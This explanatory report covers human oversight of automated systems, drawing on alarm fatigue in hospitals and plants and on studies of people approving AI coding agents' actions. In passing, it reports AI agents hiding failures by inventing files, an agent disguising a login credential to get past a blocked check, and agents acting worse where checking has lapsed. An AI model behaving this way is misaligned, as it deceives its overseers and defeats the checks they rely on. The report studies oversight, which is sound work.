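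People may lose some skills more than others. The 16 pilots whom Casner and Schooler observed also flew by hand in the same sessions. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills Among Airline Pilots* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) reported that the pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were somewhat rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. People who supervise software depend mainly on thinking skills like these.

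People who start with AI may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on debugging questions. The experiment covered a single short task, so it can't show whether the gap would last, but it supports Bainbridge's concern about the generation that follows the experts.

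Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Tired overseers approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. If the agent's developer treats these approvals as a sign of success and trains on them, the agent will produce more such plans, which people will examine even less. Each step is plausible, and evidence suggests that users prefer models that flatter them, but the full loop remains a hypothesis.

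Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan that is still unfolding. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. This is a reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that it will fail. Their practical advice doesn't depend on whether people adapt. Regular work without AI, which Bainbridge also recommended for plant operators, would preserve skills if they are fading and reduce productivity somewhat if they are not.

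### When checking less makes sense

Neville Moray (2003), in *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour*, argued that researchers were too quick to call people complacent. Someone with several things to watch should look less often at those that seldom fail, so even with the best possible strategy they will miss an occasional failure. A miss proves complacency only if the person looked less often than they should have.

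The pilots' behaviour partly supports him. During approaches to the airport, 84% of their unrelated thoughts came while they were waiting for air traffic control to assign the next altitude, when they had no callout to prepare for and mind-wandering did little harm. But when there were few such pauses, their minds wandered anyway and they missed callouts. The results of the constant-reliability experiment are also hard to explain as good strategy. People whose computer missed seven faults per block had more reason to look than those whose computer missed two, but they didn't catch a larger share. However, the groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

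Whether a check is worthwhile depends on four quantities:

chance of an error × hit rate × loss from the error > cost of the check

Take a reviewer who catches 80% of errors and spends two minutes on each check, at a cost of $2. The agent performs two kinds of action, again with invented numbers:

| | Formatting change | Command on a live database |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
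| Loss from an error | $100 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss avoided per check | $0.80 | $80 |
| Cost of the check | $2 | $2 |

Skipping the formatting checks is rational because, over 10,000 changes, it saves $20,000 in time and lets through errors that cost $8,000. Skipping the database checks saves the same amount but adds $800,000 in expected losses, even though the agent is a hundred times more reliable at this task. The database checks would be worth their cost even if the reviewer caught only one error in 20.

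Reviewers can't easily learn from experience that checking a dependable system is still worthwhile. If one database command in 10,000 goes wrong, someone who approves 1,000 unread has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and even after 10,000 the chance is about 37%. Each uneventful week makes the checks seem more pointless, although their value hasn't changed.

A clean record can justify less checking, but the record must be much longer when a failure would be severe. After *n* independent actions without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Formatting checks stop being worthwhile when fewer than one change in 40 contains an error, and 120 faultless changes are enough to show that the rate is that low. For the database, the threshold is one error in 400,000 commands, which takes 1.2 million faultless commands to establish. An update to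 the agent's model, or a new kind of task, makes the earlier record less relevant.

The calculation also assumes that errors occur independently of the checking. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by inventing files or reporting unsupported results. If an agent can predict what its overseer won't inspect, bad actions may become more common where checking has stopped, and the agent's record in checked work will look better than its record overall.

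A reviewer who skips a database check saves two minutes, while the company or its customers bear any resulting loss. Skipping can therefore be rational for the reviewer even when it is a mistake for everyone else, which is the conflict that Bastani and Cachon describe. An employer who measures reviewers by the number of items they clear makes this conflict worse.

Giving up the formatting checks could improve the database checks. Reviewing 100 formatting prompts takes more than three hours, and the reviewer learns from them that the right answer is nearly always yes. The cockpit participants detected failures well when they had nothing else to do, so a reviewer who sees only the database commands may read them more carefully.

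## Alarm overload in hospitals and process plants

With an alarm system, people don't have to keep watching for rare failures. Software compares each measurement with a limit and alerts someone when the measurement crosses it. According to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, every alarm should be relevant to the operator, have a defined response, and come early enough for the operator to carry out that response before the situation gets worse.

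Many systems produce too many alarms because engineers choose each alarm separately. An alarm set close to the normal range catches trouble early but also goes off at harmless fluctuations. A single fault can trigger several alarms, as when a stopped pump causes low flow in one pipe, low pressure in another and a rising level in the tank that feeds the pump. Each alarm may seem justified on its own, and an engineer is more likely to be blamed for leaving one out than for adding an unnecessary one.

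People who hear many alarms that need no action begin to respond slowly or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted students' work with alarms that were sometimes false. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. This is a poor strategy if true and false alarms look alike, because someone who answers one alarm in ten will miss about nine in ten of the true ones.

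### Two and a half million alarms in a month

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms that month. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day. At that rate, a nurse with two patients would hear one of their alarms about every four minutes, as well as alarms from neighbouring beds.

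Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms of six types that warn of abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. One patient, whose heart signal was weak at most of the electrodes, accounted for 5,725 of the alarms. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

True alarms seldom required treatment either. Monitors gave 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal, and 502 of them were true. One patient, whose implanted device ended each episode, accounted for 334 of the true alarms. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds or more, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. These 12 episodes were all life-threatening and occurred in six patients. Five of the six died, three of them under orders not to resuscitate.

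Nurses can easily learn to wait before responding to alarms that often stop by themselves. In one month, a 16-bed cardiac unit had 6,196 alarms for a change in the heart's electrical signal that can indicate a poor blood supply, and 91% of them stopped within a minute.

Other kinds of alarm also rarely lead to action. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites a week-long count in a children's intensive care unit, where staff recorded 2,176 alarms, of which only 119 (5.5%) led to a change in treatment. According to the systematic review *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working time reacting to alarms.

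Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how staff responded. They describe a death, reported in the press in 2010, in which a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest and nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) studied responses more systematically in *Association between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filming nurses at a children's hospital. Nurses responded more slowly if they had been exposed in the previous two hours to more alarms that needed no action. The study was observational, so nurses on the noisiest shifts may simply have been busier.

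### Drug warnings that doctors override

Hospital software also warns doctors when they order a drug that might harm the patient, for example because it interacts with another drug. The doctor can cancel the order or override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of warnings.

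Overriding a warning is often the right decision. The patient may have taken both drugs together for years, or the doctor may already plan to monitor the risk with blood tests. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts who examined overrides afterwards judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate. The range is wide partly because the studies covered different kinds of warning. An override rate, like an approval rate, is hard to interpret unless someone checks which decisions were right.

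*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined overrides of drug-interaction warnings at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already screened the warnings to minimize unimportant ones. Over three years, the software gave 24,849 warnings, and prescribers accepted 40%. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often and judged 338 of the 496 appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of conditions such as heart damage and dangerously low blood pressure.

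If the same proportions held for all the overrides, every 100 warnings would divide like this:

| | Number of warnings |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 40 |
| Overridden appropriately | 41 |
| Overridden inappropriately | 19 |

If prescribers were right to accept the 40 warnings they did, they heeded about two thirds of the warnings that mattered. The true share may be higher, because the sample came from the people who overrode most often. If prescribers had accepted every warning, they would have made no inappropriate overrides but changed 41 orders in every 100 without good reason. Some of those changes could have harmed patients by denying them the best treatment.

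### The explosion at Milford Haven

Control rooms in refineries and chemical plants have a similar problem, and their alarms also tend to arrive together. On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. A control valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open, so liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into a vessel with no way out. Around five hours later, the overflow broke a pipe, and about 20 tonnes of flammable material escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

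HSE describes a barrage of alarms that lasted the whole five hours. According to its information sheet *Better alarm handling*, the two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. If they shared the alarms equally, each had to deal with one about every five seconds.

The alarms were one of several causes. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists poor maintenance, a plant change that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. The control screens gave no overview of the process, so operators had trouble seeing that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it. That information was more useful to them than most of the 275 alarms. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, a later research report for HSE concluded that such alarm problems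 were widespread in industry and preventable.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

Two documents set the usual limits for process plants: EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of equipment users, and the American standard ISA-18.2. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines their recommendations. The figures apply to each operator's console:

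| | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | less than 1% | more than 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls to fewer than five in ten minutes. At Milford Haven, there were about 125 alarms per operator in ten minutes. The EEMUA figures come from the guide's third edition (2013), which a fourth, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), has replaced.

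The target of one alarm in ten minutes allows the time an operator needs to assess the situation, act and see the measurement begin to recover before the next alarm. By this standard, the San Francisco nurse with two patients would have a poor alarm system, at about 2.6 audible alarms in ten minutes. The comparison is loose, because many alarms take a nurse only seconds to deal with, and the IChemE Safety Centre says its benchmarks need adjusting for other industries.

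The limits on peak alarm rates matter more than the limit on the average rate. Operators hardly need alarms while a plant is running steadily, and most alarm systems fail during a serious disturbance, when operators depend on them. But a high rate on ordinary days can also do harm, because operators learn to ignore alarms. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the energy industry, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in September 1998. The control room received 300 to 400 alarms a day, or two to three every ten minutes, and operators routinely ignored them. During one incident, the control room received 8,500 alarms, about 12 a minute.

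### Cutting the load

Engineers reduce the number of alarms through a review called rationalisation. For each alarm, a team that includes operators asks what the operator should do about it. If no action is needed, the team can remove the alarm or log the event instead. The team can also group alarms that share a cause, so a stopped pump triggers one alarm instead of three.

The team then ranks the remaining alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends that about 80% be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If most alarms are high priority, operators can't use the ranking to decide which one to deal with first.

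Some useful alarms sound at the wrong time. Engineers can program the system to suppress a low-flow alarm when the pump is deliberately switched off. Operators can also "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which silences it for a limited time. For measurements that hover around a limit, engineers add a short delay, or a deadband that stops the alarm from sounding again until the measurement has moved clearly back into the normal range.

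One patient at the San Francisco hospital needed such an adjustment. The patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the monitor sounded an alarm above 130. It also kept reporting an irregular rhythm that staff already knew about. Together the two conditions caused more than 30,000 alarms in six days. Drew and colleagues point out that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and set the rhythm alarm to silent. They suggest that the monitor should propose such changes itself, because busy nurses often leave the standard settings in place.

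Reviewing every alarm takes a lot of work, so the IChemE Safety Centre suggests that existing plants with acceptable systems start with the few alarms that go off most often. Snelgar investigated the worst alarms over six months at an industrial site that had never managed its alarms. He projected that improvements could reduce the alarm rate by 40%.

*Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen et al., 2014) describes how a heart unit in a Boston hospital changed its alarms so that nurses had to act on each one that sounded. Alarms that used to stop by themselves became either silent or urgent. Audible alarms fell 89%, from 87,823 to 9,967 a week, and the unit reported no harm to patients as a result. A short trial on one unit could have missed a rare harm.

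Even experts can disagree about which alarms to remove. The Boston unit wanted to make sure nurses looked at alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a heartbeat of 50 to 100 beats a minute that starts in the lower chambers, so it gave them the highest priority. Drew and colleagues objected that guidelines recommend no treatment for this rhythm, and their hospital silenced the alarm. Silencing it would eliminate more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, only about 1% of the total.

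Alarm delays and higher limits can also slow the response to a real emergency. If the San Francisco monitors had delayed their ventricular tachycardia alarms by ten seconds, they would have given 85% fewer true alarms and still sounded for all 12 emergencies. A 30-second delay would have removed more alarms, but each of the 12 emergencies, all cardiac arrests, would have gone unreported for half a minute.

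Better detection avoids this trade-off. The monitors recorded the heart's signal from seven angles, but their software did not use all of them. In 91% of the analysed false alarms for a stopped heart, a heartbeat was visible from at least one angle. In signal detection terms, using every angle would raise the monitor's sensitivity, whereas a higher limit only makes its criterion stricter.

Plant designers also limit how much they rely on operators. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* allows at most a tenfold reduction in risk to be claimed for an operator's response to the lowest grade of safety alarm. This amounts to assuming that at least one response in ten will fail. If the plant needs a greater reduction, designers have to find it elsewhere, for example in a valve that closes automatically.

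### A legal limit on reading slides

American law directly limits the workload of cytotechnologists, who examine Pap smears and other cell samples under a microscope for signs of cancer. In 1987, the Wall Street Journal reported that laboratories were missing cervical cancers because their staff, some of whom were paid by the slide, screened too many slides too quickly. Congress responded by passing the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988.

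Under the regulations that followed, a screener may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must spread those 100 over at least eight hours, an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for only four hours may examine 50. The limit covers a screener's work at all laboratories combined.

The regulations also forbid laboratories to treat 100 as a target. A supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener based on their accuracy, and reassess it at least every six months. To measure accuracy, the laboratory re-examines at least 10% of the cervical cases that the screener judged normal. A sample of this size finds errors slowly. If a screener has passed ten abnormal slides among 1,000, a random tenth will contain one of them on average. The laboratory must include higher-risk patients in the sample, which should help.

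Evidence that heavier workloads cause misses comes mainly from laboratories where a computer helps with the search. The ThinPrep Imaging System picks out 22 areas of each slide for a person to examine, and the person looks at the whole slide only if something there seems suspicious. *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload above 100 Slides per Day* (Elsheikh et al., 2010) found that accuracy fell significantly when cytotechnologists using this system screened more than 100 slides a day. Regulators count a slide as half if the person examines only the selected areas, so the law can allow up to 200 a day. A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology later recommended that a laboratory's average stay at or below 70 a day. A screener who stays within the legal limit may therefore still be working too fast.

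The limit does keep a shortage of reviewers visible. A laboratory that has four screeners and receives 500 slides a day can't clear them by asking the screeners to work faster. At least 100 slides will be left over each day, so the laboratory has to hire someone, send the slides elsewhere or accept fewer. The software company that doubled its output had no comparable limit, so its reviewers could approve twice as many pull requests without comment.

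### What carries over to AI agents

Both the process guides and the cytology rules require the organisation to fit the work to what one person can handle. A company could do the same with agents by measuring how long a careful decision takes and then limiting the requests that reach each reviewer. It couldn't simply copy the plants' figures, because the plant standard allows ten minutes for each alarm. By those figures, an agent that asks for approval once a minute puts its supervisor on the edge of an alarm flood, but many approval prompts take only seconds to judge. Others, such as one to run a long script, could take more than ten minutes.

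Several methods for reducing alarms also have counterparts for approval prompts. A team can list the prompts that appear most often and remove those that nobody has ever had a reason to refuse. It can combine prompts that belong to one operation, or mark the few that involve irreversible actions. Time limits on permissions would also be useful. A shelved alarm returns after a set period, but when a developer tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, the permission carries over into later sessions on the same project.

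But rationalisation depends on knowing what each alarm means. Engineers can list the likely causes of a high level in a tank and write a response for each, and a cytotechnologist has learned what abnormal cells look like. A warning about an agent often has neither a known cause nor a prepared response. OpenAI's staff found the agents' message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face but let the run continue. A low alarm rate would not have helped them foresee what the board could lead to. A model monitor can also raise false alarms, which a reviewer may have to investigate from scratch.

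Plant equipment also doesn't adapt to the alarm system. A pump is no more likely to fail if engineers suppress its low-flow alarm. An AI agent, however, may find another way to do something that a check has blocked, as OpenAI's model did when it disguised a login credential. So a team that removes an approval prompt because it has never revealed a problem still has to check some of the actions the prompt covered afterwards.

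## What happens when people supervise AI agents

Studies of cockpits, hospital wards and control rooms give reason to expect that people will supervise AI agents badly, but none of those studies involved supervising an agent. Direct measurements have begun to appear in the past year. One of the largest is a trial that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code.

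### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

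Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The margin of error is about two percentage points either way. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or growing habit would produce such a decline, but the decline accounts for only about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. If everyone had done as well as the early group, about 179 testers would have refused the command and 874 would still have approved it. After 50 prompts, testers missed 95 of every 100 dangerous commands, but they would have missed 83 even at the early rate. In Mackworth's clock test, by contrast, people caught 84% of the signals at first, and their later decline accounted for about a third of their misses.

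This calculation covers only the decline within a session. Anthropic doesn't define "early", and people could start clicking "yes" out of habit within the first ten prompts. Some testers may also have had this habit before the test. Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which is enough time to learn that prompts are nearly always harmless. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Unless the timing was random, the late group may have included more people who click quickly and so reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

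Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, so their sensitivity (d′) is unknown. If they refused 3%, about the share of all prompts that Claude Code users refuse, their d′ would be about 0.8, compared with 2.85 for the imaginary reviewer who catches 80%. A d′ of 0.8 could mean that all the testers read the command and most saw nothing wrong with it, or that most never read it and the few who did recognised the danger at once. Asking testers afterwards what the prompt had said would have helped to separate these explanations.

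It is also unclear whether about 14% of people would catch nearly every such command or each person would catch about one in seven. In the first case, a company could use the careful people as reviewers. In the second, it would gain little from choosing among them, and two people working independently would together catch only about 25% of these commands.

### How far the trial applies to real work

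The testers had no code or data of their own to lose. Some may have reasoned, correctly, that a destructive command in a test environment would destroy nothing that mattered. They were also being paid to complete the study, which gave them a reason to work quickly. But knowing that somebody was evaluating them could have made them more careful than usual.

The testers' expertise is uncertain too. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its article but developers in the caption of its chart, which Simon Willison reproduces on his blog. Someone who can't read shell commands, the typed instructions an agent uses to control a computer, might approve a dangerous one even after looking at it carefully.

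The trial also covered only one kind of failure, an obviously dangerous command. Many real failures are harder to see, such as an instruction to delete a folder that looks temporary but holds the only copy of something. But developers know their own projects and may recognise a folder name that would mean nothing to a hired tester. The true hit rate could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

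Anthropic tested the approval prompts it wanted to replace and reported the result in the article announcing the replacement. The article doesn't list the commands used in the test, although the choice of commands affects how many people refuse. Willison accepts that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe. He wants independent confirmation of a different claim in the article, about malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Nobody outside the company has yet repeated the trial of human reviewers.

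Some evidence comes from real work. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the worst harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This suggests that people sometimes let serious harm through even when their own work is at stake. The figure can't show how often users catch harmful actions, because it leaves out the ones they refused and flagged sessions are not typical.

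### Approval rates and permission settings

Claude Code users approve 97% of approval prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic thinks the high approval rate suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex, and the rejected plans suggest that they review plans more closely.

The approval rate is a poor measure of attention because it depends mostly on how people treat harmless prompts. If 1% of prompts are dangerous, a reviewer who starts catching all of them instead of none lowers their approval rate by only one percentage point. A slight change in how many harmless prompts they refuse would hide the improvement. The trial is informative because it included a command that everybody should have refused.

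The comparison with plans has a similar weakness. A developer can reject a safe plan for many reasons, such as preferring another design, and doing so wastes little work because the agent hasn't started, whereas a prompt to run the tests has one sensible answer. Users may well read plans more closely, since plans are in ordinary language and concern the user's goal, but showing this would require knowing how many bad plans they accept. The 39% figure does at least rule out the idea that users agree to whatever an agent proposes.

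The 97% also covers only the prompts that people still see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows certain shell commands without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules are much broader than they look. For example, a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" also allows Python programs that delete files or send data to a stranger. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command outright and another 43% have a rule that amounts to the same thing. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules, so somewhere between a quarter and a half of users have in effect allowed everything.

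Other users turn off approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. If dangerous actions are equally common in all sessions, and users refuse as few of them as the testers did, approval prompts stop at most about 10% of dangerous actions. Broad permission rules would reduce that share further.

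People who bypass permission checks see no prompts, so they can't miss dangerous ones through inattention. They have decided, sensibly or not, that answering prompts isn't worth the trouble, though fatigue can lead to that decision. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because "permission fatigue" was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. A study of one session would not detect this effect, because irritation can build for weeks before someone changes the setting.

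### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Developers who stop approving each action can still oversee an agent by watching it run. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks for evidence of this in records of Claude Code use from before auto mode became the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions.

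Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from approving each action to actively monitoring the agent. New users who approve every action can refuse a bad one, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps with a better sense of when that is necessary.

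The same figures are compatible with people checking less. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which Anthropic acknowledges would require more human input. The agent's turns may be longer, which gives users more chances to interrupt even if they look at the screen less often. Heavy users may also have worked differently from the start. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day.

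Many interruptions don't require close attention either, because people can notice that an agent is stuck, or change their minds about what they want, without reading anything it has done. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Other reasons included that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), that the user had received enough help (7%), that they wanted to take the next step themselves (7%), and that they had changed the requirements (5%).

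Fewer interruptions wouldn't prove neglect. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A supervisor should intervene less when the agent makes fewer mistakes. Interruptions therefore have to be compared with the number of turns that needed one, as these invented figures for 100 turns show:

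| | Turns that go wrong | Interruptions | Interruptions of turns going wrong | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New user | 10 | 5 | 4 | 40% |
| Experienced user who watches closely | 10 | 9 | 8 | 80% |
| Experienced user who checks less | 32 | 9 | 8 | 25% |

Both experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, but one catches twice the new user's share of failures and the other catches much less.

Researchers could test which row is closer to reality by replaying a sample of turns, marking where the agent first went wrong, and recording whether and how soon the user stopped it. If experienced users are monitoring actively, they should stop a larger share of failing turns than new users do, and stop them sooner after the first mistake. The comparison would need tasks of similar length and difficulty, and ideally the same people early and late in their use of the tool. Records of whether the agent's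 output was visible on the screen would also help, by showing when the user could have been monitoring it.

Human involvement also seems to fall as tasks become more complex. Anthropic estimated that, for agents companies built on its models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits because Claude made the classifications and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Claude Code partly compensates by asking more questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Most of these questions concerned choices or missing information, and only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. A supervisor who relies on such questions will still miss any mistake that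 the agent makes confidently.

### People who tested the code and missed the fault

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examines what people look at and think about before they accept an agent's work, which records of clicks and interruptions leave out. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent to write six short functions. Smart glasses recorded where participants looked, and the software logged every prompt, test and edit.

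In each round of three tasks, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a fault that an automatic check caught, and one with a fault that the check missed. Participants' code had to pass the check before they could submit it, but the instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could also read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

One task was to add up a customer's charges and refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

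Participants found and repaired the silent fault in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. Lack of activity explains few of the failures, since in 65 of the 71 tasks people did more than run the compulsory check. The 43 failures divide according to how far they got:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
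| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but did not repair it | 4 |

In 28 cases, people checked the work in ways that could not have exposed the fault. In five more, the wrong result was in front of them, but they didn't realize what it meant. One participant who found the fault noticed that the supplied example never tested a particular requirement and wrote a test for it, which the code failed.

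People who missed a fault were usually confident in their work, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of failed tasks. Those who caught faults took longer, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, and spent more of that time without typing, possibly because they were reading and thinking. A company that measured oversight by counting clicks or tests would miss this time. The extra time may also be partly a result of catching the fault, since repairing it takes time.

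Fatigue is a poor explanation for these misses. Participants caught 28% of silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second, even though they had been working longer by then. Between the rounds, Dissanayake and colleagues showed them how their first three solutions had done. Afterwards, participants made extra checks about as often, but more of those checks targeted the right requirement, and they interpreted the results better. One said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap. Developers rarely get such prompt and complete feedback in ordinary work.

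Seeing an obvious fault may also make people more attentive, though perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task with an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive.

Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with agents. Beginners repaired 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did.

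The overall rate of 39% depends on which faults the researchers chose. Participants caught 75% of the refund errors but only 8% of the errors in a task about overlapping class times, where the agent's code wrongly merged classes that ran back to back. Two thirds of the agent's functions were faulty, far more than a developer would normally expect, which probably made people more suspicious. But the work had no real consequences, and one participant said they would have checked more if it had.

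### Shortcuts in everyday review

Developers who use agents at work face the same problem with much more code. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran. They usually gave it small tasks that it finished quickly, then reviewed the result.

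The developers had good reasons not to review everything. Someone else's code takes longer to understand than one's own, and after each correction the agent may have changed other parts of the program, so the developer has to read it all again. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts the developers used instead. Each saves time and works well under certain conditions, but a reviewer may not be able to tell whether those conditions hold.

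Some developers judge the work by the agent's plan. One said they looked at the plan and didn't care what the agent did in between. This would explain why Claude Code users reject so many plans and so few commands, since a developer who expects the agent to follow the plan has little reason to study each step. But checking the plan can miss mistakes in the work itself. In the biology laboratory where the agent used a single fly, a plan to average the speed of all the flies would have looked right.

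Others treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct, which is reasonable if the tests cover everything the code has to do. Several developers stressed that the approach depends on good tests. The silent faults in *Looks Fine to Me* were designed to pass the available checks, so people who trusted those checks had no reason to look further.

Developers also skim summaries, file names and changes for anything odd. Passi and Singh describe a careful version of this in the biology laboratory, where an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. A researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. Knowing that these move alternately when a fly walks, the researcher could tell within seconds that something was wrong if the plot didn't show this pattern.

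The same picture can look right even when the labels are wrong. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB, another programming language used for the analysis, numbers it 1. An agent that passes data between them without adjusting for this attaches every label to the neighbouring video frame. The program runs without errors and the legs in the picture still alternate, so a reviewer who did not know that the data had moved between the two languages would not think to look for the mistake.

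Some reviewers take the shortcut of trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects, where they are least able to detect an error. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. The developer had read every line and thought they "looked legit", but admitted to being no judge of Go. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although two agents can misunderstand a task in the same way, especially if the instructions caused the misunderstanding.

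The developers checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that other teams would depend on, while another let an agent "run wild" on a demo prototype. Dhanorkar and colleagues therefore describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Their interviews can't show how many errors got through, and most participants worked at well-funded companies with early access to new tools. People with less experience of programming or agents would probably find it harder to judge when a shortcut is safe.

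### Fatigue, understanding and incentives

In the trial of 1,053 testers, people missed about 12 more dangerous commands in every 100 after 50 or more prompts than they did early in a session. Fatigue can explain this increase. Shorter sessions or fewer prompts might prevent some of these misses, but a rested reviewer who performed as testers did early on would still approve five out of six dangerous commands. People may also grow tired of prompts and turn them off.

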